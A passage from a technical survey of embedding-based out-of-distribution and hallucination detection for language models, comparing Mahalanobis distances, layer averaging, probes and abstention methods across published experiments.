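| Input distance | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Relative input distance | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Logistic regression on inputs | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
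| Output distance | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Relative output distance | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Logistic regression on outputs | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

Almost any embedding score detects the far shifts, so the two news columns are a better test. Perplexity does worse than chance on CNN/Daily Mail, which means the model usually assigns higher probability to its summaries of those articles than to its summaries of BBC articles. Averaging perplexity over ten randomly perturbed runs of the model takes ten times the compute and gives only 0.497. Subtracting the background raises the input distance's result from 0.651 to 0.828, while using outputs instead of inputs raises the plain distance's result to 0.944. Ren and colleagues suggest that outputs work well here because bad summaries, such as repetitive or irrelevant ones, look very different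 from human-written ones.

Hofmann and colleagues later tested learned attention pooling, in place of the plain average, on the same summarization task.

For translation, the researchers trained a smaller model on English–French sentence pairs. They fitted the reference and background Gaussians to 100,000 pairs each, taking the background pairs from the web. The relative input distance usually did slightly better than the relative output distance, reversing the earlier ranking.

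| Score | News (2014) | Legal | Medical | Koran | IT | Subtitles | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.570 | 0.392 | 0.363 | 0.657 | 0.343 | 0.359 | 0.633 |
| Input distance | 0.534 | 0.511 | 0.704 | 0.737 | 0.828 | 0.900 | 0.668 |
| Relative input distance | 0.798 | 0.389 | 0.840 | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.969 | 0.943 |
| Relative output distance | 0.786 | 0.355 | 0.845 | 0.939 | 0.951 | 0.959 | 0.922 |

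The relative distances clearly fail on legal text by the experiment's own standard. With AUROCs of 0.389 and 0.355, they usually rank legal sentences as more familiar than unused sentences from the training distribution. Ren and colleagues looked to vocabulary for an explanation. Of the distinct words in the legal test set, 48.8% also occur in the training data, a higher share than in any other test set, including the unused training-distribution sentences (45.4%). When longer word sequences are included, legal text has the second-highest overlap. This is consistent with the low scores, but an overlap count can't establish that shared wording caused them.

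The researchers also tried single sentences from general web documents as the background. Results on most datasets barely changed, so they conclude that the method is robust to the choice of background. But on legal text, the AUROC of the relative input distance fell further, from 0.389 to 0.269.

The model also translated the legal sentences better than any other test set. They averaged 0.781 on BLEURT, an automatic measure designed to agree with human judgements, compared with 0.674 for held-out sentences from the training distribution. A detector that rejected legal text would have discarded the model's best translations. The relative input distance often flags the 2014 news sentences, with an AUROC of 0.798, although their BLEURT score of 0.731 is also higher than that of the held-out sentences.

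### Using the score to decide when to abstain

A user cares more about whether a summary is good than about which dataset the article came from, so Ren and colleagues tested what they call selective generation, in which the system shows the outputs predicted to be good and withholds the rest. The human ratings described earlier cover 400 summaries, 100 from each of four datasets. Each rating is the median of three raters' scores.

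Kendall's τ measures how well a score predicts these ratings. It is the share of pairs of summaries that the score ranks in the same order as the raters, minus the share that it ranks in the opposite order. τ is 1 for a perfect score and about 0 for an uninformative one. The researchers flipped the signs of perplexity and distance, so a positive τ below means a lower perplexity or distance goes with a better summary. They also tested an entailment score, in which a separate model checks whether the summary follows from the article.

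| Score | BBC | CNN/Daily Mail | Reddit stories | Dialogues | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Entailment score | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |
| Relative input distance | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Relative output distance | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity and relative output distance | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |

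The relative input distance predicts quality fairly well across the four datasets combined but hardly at all within most of them, so it must work mainly by distinguishing the datasets from one another. The relative output distance does better within the unfamiliar datasets but is almost useless on BBC articles. Perplexity works best on familiar text and worst on dialogues. The entailment score predicts the quality of summaries of familiar articles better than both.

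Because perplexity and distance fail in different cases, Ren and colleagues combined them. Their simplest method adds percentile ranks, so a summary at the 80th percentile for perplexity and the 60th for distance scores 140. The system withholds the summaries with the highest scores. A second method, linear regression, fits weights for perplexity and the two relative distances on a tenth of the data, using an automatic quality measure as the target. It reached a τ of 0.422 on all four datasets together, slightly above the 0.415 for the sum of ranks.

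To measure the practical benefit, the researchers withheld a growing share of the summaries and averaged the ratings of the rest. The combined scores gave the best average for almost every share withheld. The first 30% or so of the summaries that the system withheld were all of Reddit stories and dialogues.

The average ratings of the four datasets show roughly how much recognizing a summary's dataset would help by itself. The average over all 400 summaries is 0.54. Withholding 30% of them, chosen at random from the Reddit and dialogue summaries, would raise the average of the rest to about 0.59, and withholding every Reddit and dialogue summary, a 50% abstention rate, would raise it to 0.66. Any further gain has to come from picking out the bad summaries within a dataset.

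Logistic regression was nearly perfect at detecting unfamiliar articles but worse at this task. Its scores for near and far shifts overlap heavily, so they cannot separate a CNN article, which the model usually summarizes fairly well, from a dialogue, which it usually summarizes badly. The relative distance places the news articles between the two extremes, so it can be the more useful score despite its lower AUROC.

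In translation, distance did better than perplexity when the system withheld more than 65% of the sentences, and worse at lower rates. Combining the two helped again, and did slightly better than COMET, a separate network trained on human judgements of translations.

### One Gaussian for many kinds of text

Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) object in *RAINPROOF* that the Mahalanobis distance assumes the reference texts form a single cluster. A detector for a classifier avoids this problem by fitting a Gaussian to each class, but a translation model's inputs have no classes, even though they may form several clusters.

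Suppose half the reference texts lie near −5 on some feature and half near 5, with a variance of 1 within each cluster. A single Gaussian fitted to all of them has a mean of 0 and a variance of 26. A text at 0, where there are no reference texts, gets a distance of 0, so it is rated as familiar as possible. A typical text at 5 gets 25/26, or about 0.96. Subtracting the distance to a broad background centred on 0 still ranks the text at 0 as more familiar. With a background variance of 100, the relative distances are 0 and 0.71.

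Darrin and colleagues support the objection with two-dimensional plots of a translation model's embeddings, which show several clumps. The plots suggest that the Gaussian assumption is wrong, but they don't measure how many detection errors it causes. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022), which fits a Gaussian at every layer, had already defended the assumption as a reasonable default. Among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy and so assumes the least beyond those two quantities. The same work concedes that embeddings sometimes aren't Gaussian and says it is unclear what would fit better.

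Ren and colleagues' experiments partly test this, because they include a score that makes no assumption about clusters, the distance from a new text to its thousandth-nearest reference text. On the input embeddings of CNN/Daily Mail articles, this score reached an AUROC of 0.887, better than both the plain distance (0.651) and the relative distance (0.828). It did worse than both on the input embeddings of the other four datasets and on the output embeddings of all five. The single Gaussian may therefore make detection somewhat worse on near shifts, but not in general. The comparison isn't quite fair to the nearest-neighbour score, because its settings came from an earlier paper and weren't tuned for summaries.

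The alternative from Darrin and colleagues avoids hidden states altogether. Rainproof uses the probabilities that the model assigns to every possible next token, which makes it suitable for models whose internal states are inaccessible. One version compares each of these distributions $p$ with the uniform distribution $u$, which gives every token the same probability. With the settings they recommend, the comparison is

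$$D(p, u) = -2\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i u_i},$$

averaged over the output. With only two possible tokens, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5) give 0 and (1, 0) gives about 0.69. Darrin and colleagues describe the score as a measure of uncertainty, but by this formula it is highest when the model is most certain.

The other version does use reference texts. It averages the next-token distributions over an output and finds the reference text whose average is most similar. An output needs only one close match to count as in-distribution, however many clusters the reference texts form.

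They tested both versions on translation models given text in a related language, such as Catalan in place of Spanish, or on an unfamiliar subject, such as medicine. They also tested a chatbot on unfamiliar kinds of dialogue. The last column of the table shows the change in BLEU after filtering. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by comparing its word sequences with those of a human translation. The average score before filtering was 48.1.

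| Score | AUROC, language shifts | AUROC, subject shifts | AUROC, dialogue shifts | Change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainproof without reference texts | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 | +6.7 |
| Rainproof with reference texts | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 | +2.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 | +2.2 |
| Likelihood of the output | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 | +7.2 |

For each of the three types of shift, at least one version of Rainproof beats the plain Mahalanobis distance, but neither version beats it on all three. These results don't show that Rainproof would beat the relative Mahalanobis distance, which did much better than the plain one on near shifts in Ren and colleagues' experiments.

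The likelihood of the output, which carries the same information as perplexity, was the worst of the four detectors but improved the translations most. It removed the fewest sentences, about 26%, while the others removed 32% to 34%. It had an advantage, because Darrin and colleagues fine-tuned the translation model further for this baseline.

On the subject shifts, filtering by Mahalanobis distance removed 63% of the unfamiliar sentences and slightly lowered the average BLEU of what remained, from 46.2 to 45.4. The model had translated the unfamiliar sentences almost as well as the familiar ones, so there was little to gain by removing them. Rainproof with reference texts also lowered average BLEU, from 43.3 for all the unfamiliar sentences to 37.4 for the ones it kept.

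All four scores in the table were weaker on BLOOMZ, a multilingual instruction-following model. Darrin and colleagues asked it to translate German, which its developers had not deliberately included in its training. The Mahalanobis distance detected the German sentences with an AUROC of 0.66, and Rainproof scored 0.71 with reference texts and 0.58 without. Narrowing the subject doesn't necessarily make detection easier, since Wang and colleagues found that single-layer distances work poorly on mathematics problems.

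## Which layers work best for out-of-distribution detection?

Ren and colleagues took all their embeddings from the final layer, as did Podolskiy and colleagues with their classifiers of assistant requests. A classifier's final layer is an obvious choice because its output determines the label, but training optimizes that layer for choosing among known labels, so it may lose the features that mark a text as unfamiliar. Researchers have tried to recover those features by averaging embeddings across layers, by scoring each layer separately and combining the scores, and by training the layers to specialize.

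### What fine-tuning can remove

A classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative might have an intermediate layer with one feature for sentiment and another for formality. The label depends only on sentiment, so training doesn't require the later layers to preserve formality. If they drop it, a favourable review and a cheerful letter to a bank can have the same final vector, and no distance computed from that vector can separate them.

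Shrinking a feature such as formality would not change the Mahalanobis distance. If the final layer divided formality by 100, the reference variance and every squared deviation along that feature would fall by a factor of 10,000, so their ratio would stay the same. The distance would fail to detect a change in formality only if the final layer removed formality or made it inseparable from other variation.

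*Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence of such losses. The study used four reference datasets: SST-2 (short film reviews), IMDB (longer film reviews), TREC-10 (questions sorted by type) and 20 Newsgroups (posts sorted by topic). The OOD texts came from datasets for other tasks. The table shows FPR95 for the final-layer embeddings of Sentence-BERT and SimCSE, before and after fine-tuning on the reference dataset. ID is the positive class, so false positives are OOD texts that the detector accepts as ID.

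| Reference dataset | Sentence-BERT, before | Sentence-BERT, after | SimCSE, before | SimCSE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 21.02 | 35.02 | 42.02 | 44.43 |
| IMDB | 2.40 | 5.65 | 9.51 | 2.30 |
| TREC-10 | 19.03 | 0.78 | 62.68 | 2.69 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 3.63 | 12.13 | 0.00 | 19.56 |

Fine-tuning greatly improves detection on TREC-10 but makes it worse on SST-2 and 20 Newsgroups. Podolskiy and colleagues found that it helps with requests to virtual assistants. These results are compatible if fine-tuning discards information that isn't needed to predict the labels. Detection would then improve when that information was noise and get worse when it distinguished the unfamiliar texts.

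Detection also depends on how long the classifier is trained. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, saved copies of their classifiers at several points between 1,000 and 20,000 training steps. Accuracy levelled off after about 2,000 steps on three datasets and 6,000 on the fourth, but detection generally kept getting worse as training continued, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would miss the decline. The Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa was an exception.

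### Averaging over tokens and layers

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to average the tokens at each layer and then average the layers:

$$P = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar{h}^{(\ell)}.$$

The sum leaves out the input embeddings. It has as many features as a single hidden state, so the detector still needs only one covariance matrix. The classifier does not need to be retrained.

For the main experiment, they fine-tuned the 12-layer version of RoBERTa five times on each reference dataset and scored texts by Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. They tested the two averages separately and together to distinguish their effects. The table gives FPR95, averaged over the four reference datasets.

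| | Final layer | Average of all 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| **CLS vector** | 17.42 | 13.26 |
| **Mean of all tokens** | 14.82 | 3.12 |

Averaging tokens alone lowers FPR95 by 2.6 points, and averaging layers alone lowers it by 4.2. Doing both lowers it by 14.3 points, about twice the sum of the separate gains. One plausible reason is that the CLS token starts with the same input embedding in every text, so its early hidden states contain little information about the text. The other tokens carry that information from the start, which makes the early layers worth including.

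The improvement varies widely between datasets. On SST-2, FPR95 falls from 48.82 to 10.67, which accounts for two-thirds of the overall improvement. On TREC-10 and IMDB, FPR95 was already below 3, so it could not fall much further.

The gain also depends on the encoder. Chen and colleagues report that averaging over tokens and layers raises AUROC by 2.5 percentage points for RoBERTa and 4.7 for ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, but by less than one point for BERT itself. BERT's AUROC falls slightly on TREC-10.

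Some layers might add only noise, so Chen and colleagues also looked for the best of the 4,095 possible subsets of the twelve layers. For a RoBERTa model trained on SST-2, the best subset contained seven layers, and its AUROC was only 0.3% higher than that of all twelve. They chose this subset using the test data, including the OOD texts, so 0.3% is an optimistic estimate of the gain from choosing layers carefully. Using every layer is a sensible default in this setting.

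### Style, length and topic

Chen and colleagues call it a background shift when a text's style or format is new, and a semantic shift when its topic is new. Most of their OOD datasets differ from the reference data in both ways, so they ran four more tests in which one kind of shift dominates. The table gives AUROC for the final-layer CLS vector and for the average over tokens and layers.

| Reference data | OOD data | Main change | Average text length | CLS vector | Average |
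|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | Style | 19 and 230 | 69.86 | 97.57 |
| SST-2 | Customer Reviews | Style | 19 and 20 | 75.46 | 82.26 |
| Five news categories | 36 other news categories | Topic | 30 and 29 | 83.41 | 83.83 |
| Requests with 150 intents | Requests with other intents | Topic | 8 and 9 | 97.58 | 97.88 |

Averaging adds nearly 28 points on IMDB but less than half a point on each topic shift. The gain is small even on news, where the CLS vector leaves plenty of room for improvement.

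IMDB reviews are about twelve times as long as SST-2 reviews, so a detector might separate the two datasets largely by length. Another experiment makes this more plausible. Chen and colleagues trained small classifiers to recover ten properties of a sentence, including its length, from its embedding, using RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SST-2. Accuracy on sentence length was 48.63% with the final-layer CLS vector, 61.69% when averaging only over tokens, 67.74% when averaging only over layers, and 91.31% when averaging over both.

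No other property gained as much as length. Accuracy on verb tense, for example, rose only from 83.99% to 88.46%. Length may be easy to recover because RoBERTa adds a position vector to each input embedding. The average of the first 20 position vectors differs from the average of the first 200, and early layers probably keep more of that difference than late ones.

Length can't explain all of the gain from averaging, because averaging still adds 6.8 points on Customer Reviews, which has almost the same average length as SST-2. But those reviews are about commercial products instead of films, so the subject changes along with the style. Chen and colleagues don't include a detector that only counts words, which would have been a useful control. If such a detector did nearly as well on IMDB, most of the 28-point gain there would be available without any embedding.

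The type of shift also determines how useful the warning is. A classifier trained on SST-2 may well label an IMDB review correctly, but any label it gives an unsupported request is wrong. Averaging improves detection most for the reviews and hardly at all for the unsupported requests.

### When averaging makes the distance worse

Colombo and colleagues also averaged layers, but replaced the Mahalanobis distance with a measure called integrated rank-weighted depth. The detector picks $K$ random directions and projects the new text and the reference texts onto each. Let $p_k(x)$ be the fraction of reference texts that lie at or below the new text $x$ along direction $k$. The depth is

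$$D(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min\{p_k(x),\, 1 - p_k(x)\}.$$

Suppose ten reference texts lie at the integers from 1 to 10 along some direction. A text at 4.5 has four of them below it and six above, so its depth in that direction is 0.4, the smaller of the two fractions. Texts at 50 and 500 both have a depth of 0 because the measure depends only on rank. A low average depth across directions marks a text as OOD. The method needs no covariance matrix and doesn't assume that the embeddings are Gaussian.

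Colombo and colleagues compared the two measures on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, using the same four reference datasets as Chen and colleagues. Each AUROC in the table is an average over 1,440 combinations of datasets, encoders, random seeds and stages of training. Concatenation joins the layers' vectors end to end instead of averaging them.

| | Final layer | Average of layers | Layers concatenated |
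|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 93.8 | 81.2 | 90.4 |
| Rank-weighted depth | 92.6 | 97.0 | 96.1 |

Averaging layers improves the depth score but lowers the Mahalanobis score by more than 12 points, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found. The choice of encoder doesn't explain the conflict, since the Mahalanobis score also falls when RoBERTa is the only encoder, from 91.7 to 82.8. Colombo and colleagues suggest that a Gaussian may fit averaged layers poorly, but Chen and colleagues also fitted Gaussians to averaged layers, and their detector improved.

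Another possible cause is the covariance estimate. Chen and colleagues estimate one matrix from all the classes together, while Colombo and colleagues measure distance using only the training texts that share the new text's predicted label. Their 20 Newsgroups training set has 15,056 texts in 20 classes, or about 750 per class, which is too few for an invertible covariance matrix with the standard BERT's 768 features. The same shortage affects the final layer, so it can't be the whole explanation, and neither paper tests it.

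The depth score isn't always better either. On TREC-10, the Mahalanobis distance at the final layer has an AUROC of 99.0, compared with 97.6 for depth with averaged layers. Depth's largest advantage is on SST-2, where its AUROC is 93.8, compared with 86.3 for the Mahalanobis distance.

### Scoring each layer separately

Averaging embeddings across layers gives every layer the same weight, even if one separates OOD texts far better than the rest. Identifying that layer so it can be used alone requires examples of OOD texts. Suppose the reference texts score between 1 and 5 at both layer 4 and layer 9. If OOD texts score 9 at layer 4 and 3 at layer 9, layer 4 is the better choice, but the reference scores would be the same if the two OOD scores were swapped. Lee and colleagues, working with images, fitted their layer weights to a small validation set that included OOD examples from each test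 dataset, but a deployed system usually has no such examples.

Choosing a layer using a stand-in set of OOD texts is risky, because the best layer changes with the kind of shift. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) shows this with a BERT emotion classifier. The layers that contributed most to detecting newsgroup posts differed from those that contributed most to detecting sentence pairs from a reasoning test, and the final layer was not the most useful in either case.

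The paper's method therefore combines the scores from all the layers without using OOD examples:

1. Compute an anomaly score for each reference text at every layer, such as its Mahalanobis distance to a class.
2. For each class, train a standard anomaly detector on these sequences of scores.
3. Score the new text at every layer, and measure how unusual its sequence is for each class.
4. Take the lowest result across the classes, since a familiar text should look normal for at least one of them.

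A text's sequence of scores across layers can contain information that is lost when the scores are averaged. For example, if familiar texts usually score about the same at two layers, a text that scores 5 at one and 1 at the other is unusual, even though its average is the same as that of an ordinary text that scores 3 at both.

The researchers tested the method on about 180 pairs of datasets in English, French, German and Spanish. One of their anomaly detectors is an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to isolate each point. The table compares it with several alternatives, with AUROC again as a percentage. The last column shows the result for an oracle that knows the best single layer for each test.

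| Score computed at each layer | Final layer | Mean over layers | Isolation forest | Rank-weighted depth | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 92 | 74 | 94 | 81 | 95 |
| Cosine similarity to the nearest reference text | 92 | 93 | 94 | 99 | 97 |
| Rank-weighted depth | 66 | 84 | 89 | 82 | 90 |

The isolation forest beats the final layer in every row and comes within three points of the oracle. The result of 99 exceeds the oracle's, which is possible because the oracle can use only one layer at a time. But applying depth to the other two scores gives only 81 and 82. The researchers identified the best combination of score and aggregator from its results on OOD data, so the isolation forest's average over the three rows, 92 compared with 84 for the final layer, is a fairer estimate of what a user could expect.

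A plain mean of the layers' Mahalanobis distances does much worse than the final layer alone, scoring 74 rather than 92. Chen and colleagues again found the opposite. Summing the distances from all 12 layers lowered their FPR95 from 17.42 to 7.24 with CLS vectors, and to 3.78 with averaged tokens. Summing and averaging rank texts in the same order, so that difference doesn't explain the conflict. As in the conflict over averaged embeddings, Chen and colleagues used one covariance matrix for all classes, while the other group fitted one per class.

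In Chen and colleagues' tests, averaging the embeddings still did slightly better than summing the distances, with an FPR95 of 3.12. Averaging also takes less computation, because summing requires a separate set of class means and a separate covariance matrix for each layer.

### Training the layers to specialize

Both kinds of combination use the fine-tuned layers unchanged. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Natural Language Understanding via Implicit Layer Ensemble* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduces LaCL, a method that trains the layers to be useful for detection. LaCL averages BERT's token embeddings at each layer, compresses each average to 64 numbers with a small network, and joins the results from the 12 layers into one embedding with 768 features.

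Contrastive learning pulls the embeddings of requests with the same intent together and pushes the others apart. Training also penalizes compressed features that take similar values in adjacent layers, which encourages the layers to encode different information. The detector scores a new request by its cosine similarity to the nearest training request.

Cho and colleagues created near shifts by training on some of a dataset's intents and holding out the rest, and far shifts by testing on unrelated requests. CLINC150 is the dataset of 150 intents mentioned earlier, Banking77 covers 77 kinds of banking request, and Snips contains commands for a voice assistant. The table gives FPR95, with ID as the positive class. The first two columns of results are for an ordinary BERT classifier.

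| Reference data | OOD data | Final layer | Sum over layers | LaCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of CLINC150's intents | The other half (near) | 38.97 | 37.18 | 26.59 |
| Half of Banking77's intents | The other half (near) | 55.56 | 52.52 | 35.71 |
| CLINC150 | Its unsupported requests (far) | 12.13 | 10.20 | 6.67 |
| CLINC150 | Banking77 (far) | 13.10 | 10.69 | 4.86 |
| CLINC150 | Snips (far) | 27.10 | 11.54 | 8.06 |

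Summing the ordinary classifier's scores across layers helps a lot on Snips but only a little on the near shifts, where Cho and colleagues found that the sum often did worse than the best single layer. LaCL improves on both baselines in every row. It also had the lowest FPR95 in their four other tests, which held out a quarter or three-quarters of the intents.

These gains are mainly on new topics, where averaging had helped little in Chen and colleagues' experiments. But in a separate set of runs on half of Banking77, nearly four-fifths of the improvement came from contrastive training rather than from combining layers. Contrastive training alone lowered FPR95 from the ordinary classifier's 55.39 to 39.55. Connecting all the layers then lowered it to 37.62, and adding the penalty on similar layers lowered it to 35.13. Leaving out the lower six layers at test time raised it to 37.34, so those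 layers help even though they are weak detectors by themselves.

LaCL also requires its own training procedure, whereas the other methods work with an existing classifier. It can still accept an out-of-distribution input that shares a keyword with a known topic. For example, it accepted "What oil is best for chicken" as a request about changing a car's oil, and "Who invented the internet" as a question about who made the assistant.

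### From encoders to decoders

All four studies use BERT-type encoders trained to sort texts into classes, although *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* calls its models decoders. The results don't carry over directly to chatbots, which use decoders. For example, Chen and colleagues averaged the vector of the first token, CLS, across layers. This would be useless in a decoder, where the first token's vector reflects only that token.

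The final layer of a decoder also differs from that of a sentiment classifier because it must predict the next token. Style helps with that, since the next word of a legal contract is unlikely to be slang, so training is less likely to remove it. Averaging layers may therefore recover less information in a decoder, and the 14-point drop in FPR95 on RoBERTa is not a reliable estimate of how much.

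## Can the same embeddings reveal a hallucinated answer?

A false answer can be as ordinary as a true one. "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1899" differs from the true sentence only in the year, which should be 1889, so there is no obvious reason for a score that measures distance from familiar text to separate them. Ren and colleagues' distance scores were likewise almost useless for telling bad summaries of familiar BBC articles from good ones.

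Detecting hallucinations therefore requires further information about correctness. Researchers have measured distance from correct answers rather than from familiar text, trained probes on labelled answers, and checked whether several answers to the same question agree.

### Distance from correct answers

In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) tested whether Mahalanobis distances predict the quality of a decoder's answers. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven summarization and question-answering datasets. They marked answers to arithmetic problems and multiple-choice questions as right or wrong, and gave other answers graded scores, mostly from AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency.

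Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). Suppose a system discards its answers one by one, most uncertain first, while a researcher plots the average quality of the rest. PRR rescales the area under that curve so that discarding at random scores 0 and discarding the worst answers first scores 1.

Distances computed from averaged embeddings mostly failed this test. Both the plain and the relative distance usually had a PRR near or below zero, and using embeddings from intermediate layers didn't help. The exception was GSM8k, a set of arithmetic word problems, but even there the distances did no better than the probability the model assigned to its answer.

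Vazhentsev and colleagues' alternative is to compute a distance for each token of the answer and average the distances afterwards. The order matters because deviations in opposite directions cancel when one averages the vectors first. Suppose there is a single feature with mean 0 and variance 1, and an answer has two tokens with the values 3 and −3. Their average is 0, which has a distance of 0. Each token alone has a distance of 9, so the average distance is 9. In general, if both calculations use the same mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$,

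$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{MD}(h_t) = \mathrm{MD}(\bar{h}) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(h_t-\bar{h})^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h_t-\bar{h}).$$

The last term measures the tokens' spread around their average, and mean pooling discards it. The two methods also used different means and covariances in the experiments, because one fits its Gaussian to averages and the other to single tokens.

The researchers also changed the reference data. Even when a general-purpose model's training data is available, the model may perform badly on parts of it. So they had the model answer a set of training questions and fitted the Gaussian only to tokens from its good answers. On five datasets, an answer counted as good if it exactly matched the reference answer, and on the others it needed an AlignScore above 0.3. A large distance then means that a token is unlike those in the model's good answers.

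This filter raised PRR substantially, by 0.2 to 0.3, on MedQUAD, a set of medical questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The formula and the language model were the same with and without the filter, so the improvement came from using correctness labels to choose the reference data.

Token distances usually worked best at the middle layers, but the full method uses every layer. It compresses the layers' distances into ten numbers, then predicts the answer's quality from them with a linear regression. This regression needs labels too. Another version adds the answer's probability as an input.

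The table shows PRR for Llama 3.1 8B. Among the detectors, SAPLMA is a probe from Azaria and Mitchell, and EigenScore compares several sampled answers. Both are explained below. SciQ contains science questions, TriviaQA has general-knowledge questions, and MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions.

| Score | TruthfulQA | SciQ | TriviaQA | GSM8k | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.277 | 0.582 | 0.687 | 0.380 | 0.405 |
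| Regression on relative token distances | 0.251 | 0.542 | 0.394 | 0.606 | 0.504 |
| The same regression with probability added | 0.353 | 0.542 | 0.702 | 0.642 | 0.816 |
| SAPLMA | 0.112 | 0.388 | 0.522 | 0.598 | 0.481 |
| EigenScore | 0.023 | 0.373 | 0.619 | 0.430 | 0.196 |

Used alone, the distances beat probability only on GSM8k and MMLU. On TriviaQA they do much worse, and adding them to probability raises its PRR by only 0.015. On MMLU, the combination does far better than either one alone. It fails clearly on summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles, where it scored 0.016 and perplexity alone scored 0.242, with quality measured by AlignScore.

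### Distance from false answers

If correct answers make a useful reference set, false answers might make a useful second one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, built a detector called PALE on this idea. They prompt a strong model, usually Claude, to write a truthful answer and a hallucinated answer to each training question, so nobody has to label answers by hand. Another language model then processes each question with its answer, and PALE fits one Gaussian to the embeddings of the truthful answers and one to those of the hallucinated answers. Its contrastive Mahalanobis score is

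$$\delta(z) = \mathrm{MD}_{\text{hal}}(z) - \mathrm{MD}_{\text{true}}(z).$$

An embedding at a distance of 9 from the hallucinated answers and 1 from the truthful ones scores 9 − 1 = 8. A high score should therefore indicate a truthful answer, although the paper's text states the opposite.

The formula resembles the relative Mahalanobis distance, with hallucinated answers in place of background text. This substitution turns the detector into a classifier that identifies which of two labelled groups an answer resembles more, rather than whether the answer is unusual.

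The paper defines the embedding as an average over tokens, but its experiments use the last-token embedding of the question and answer together. Li and colleagues found that middle layers worked best. When testing, they count a model's own answer as truthful if its similarity to the reference answer is above 0.5 on BLEURT, the automatic measure that Ren and colleagues used for translations.

In one experiment on TruthfulQA, using both truthful and hallucinated answers as reference data improved AUROC by an average of 11.7% over using only truthful answers, and by 39.0% over using only hallucinated ones. Distance from correct answers thus provides much of the signal, but examples of errors add to it. Those examples may differ from real hallucinations, because a model instructed to write something false won't necessarily make the same errors as one asked for a correct answer.

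### Probes on hidden states

Later papers usually trace probes for hallucination to Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). Their method, SAPLMA, trains a small neural network to predict from a hidden state whether a statement is true. The training statements are built from a database of facts, and a statement is labeled false if it conflicts with the database. Studies that reproduce the method use the last token's hidden state, often from a middle layer.

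The language model under study doesn't write these statements, so its hidden states may differ from those it has when it makes an error of its own. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States of Large Language Models*, address this with a method called MIND, which collects and labels the model's own errors automatically:

1. Take a Wikipedia article and cut it off just before a randomly chosen name or other entity.
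2. Have the model continue the text to the end of the sentence.
3. Label the continuation correct if it begins with the original entity, and a hallucination if the entity doesn't appear in it at all.
4. Train a small neural network to predict the label from the hidden states.

The rule is easy to apply but crude. If an article says that a singer "was born in" Leeds and the model writes "1962" instead of "Leeds", the rule would label the sentence a hallucination even though it may be true.

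To decide which hidden states to use, Su and colleagues trained the network on 5,000 continuations from Llama 2 13B Chat and tested it on another 5,000.

| Layers | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | Average of all | 65.29% |
| First and last | Average of all | 69.29% |
| Last | Average of all | 69.86% |
| All, averaged | Average of all | 70.54% |
| All, averaged | Last token | 69.86% |
| Last | Last token | 71.23% |
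| Last | Mean of the average and the last token | 71.91% |

At the last layer, the last token beats the average by 1.4 percentage points, and combining them adds another 0.7. With 5,000 test examples, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the table doesn't establish a ranking among the best rows. The comparison may also be unfair to averaging, because the formulas average over the whole input sequence. That sequence seems to include the Wikipedia text before the continuation, and those tokens can't reflect an error that comes after them. The table has no results for a single intermediate layer, or for the exact-answer token, a token within the answer that some studies use instead of the last one.

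Su and colleagues chose the last token's embedding from the last layer and tested MIND on text from six models. Human annotators checked each sentence against Wikipedia and web search results, and the dataset includes only sentences on which two annotators agreed. MIND's scores correlated with the human labels at 0.43 to 0.52, depending on the model, while SAPLMA's correlated at −0.14 to 0.05.

The source of the training text appears to explain part of this gap. Su and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 when they trained a MIND detector for OPT-7B on OPT's own continuations, but 0.22 when they trained it on text that MPT-7B had written and OPT had only processed.

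Other probes do average, but over fewer tokens. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trains a logistic regression on the mean of the response tokens at one layer and leaves out the question and the source text. Faithful and unfaithful responses to the same source share those tokens, so including them would add nothing that separates the two. For a linear probe with weights $w$,

$$w^{\top}\bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w^{\top}h_t,$$

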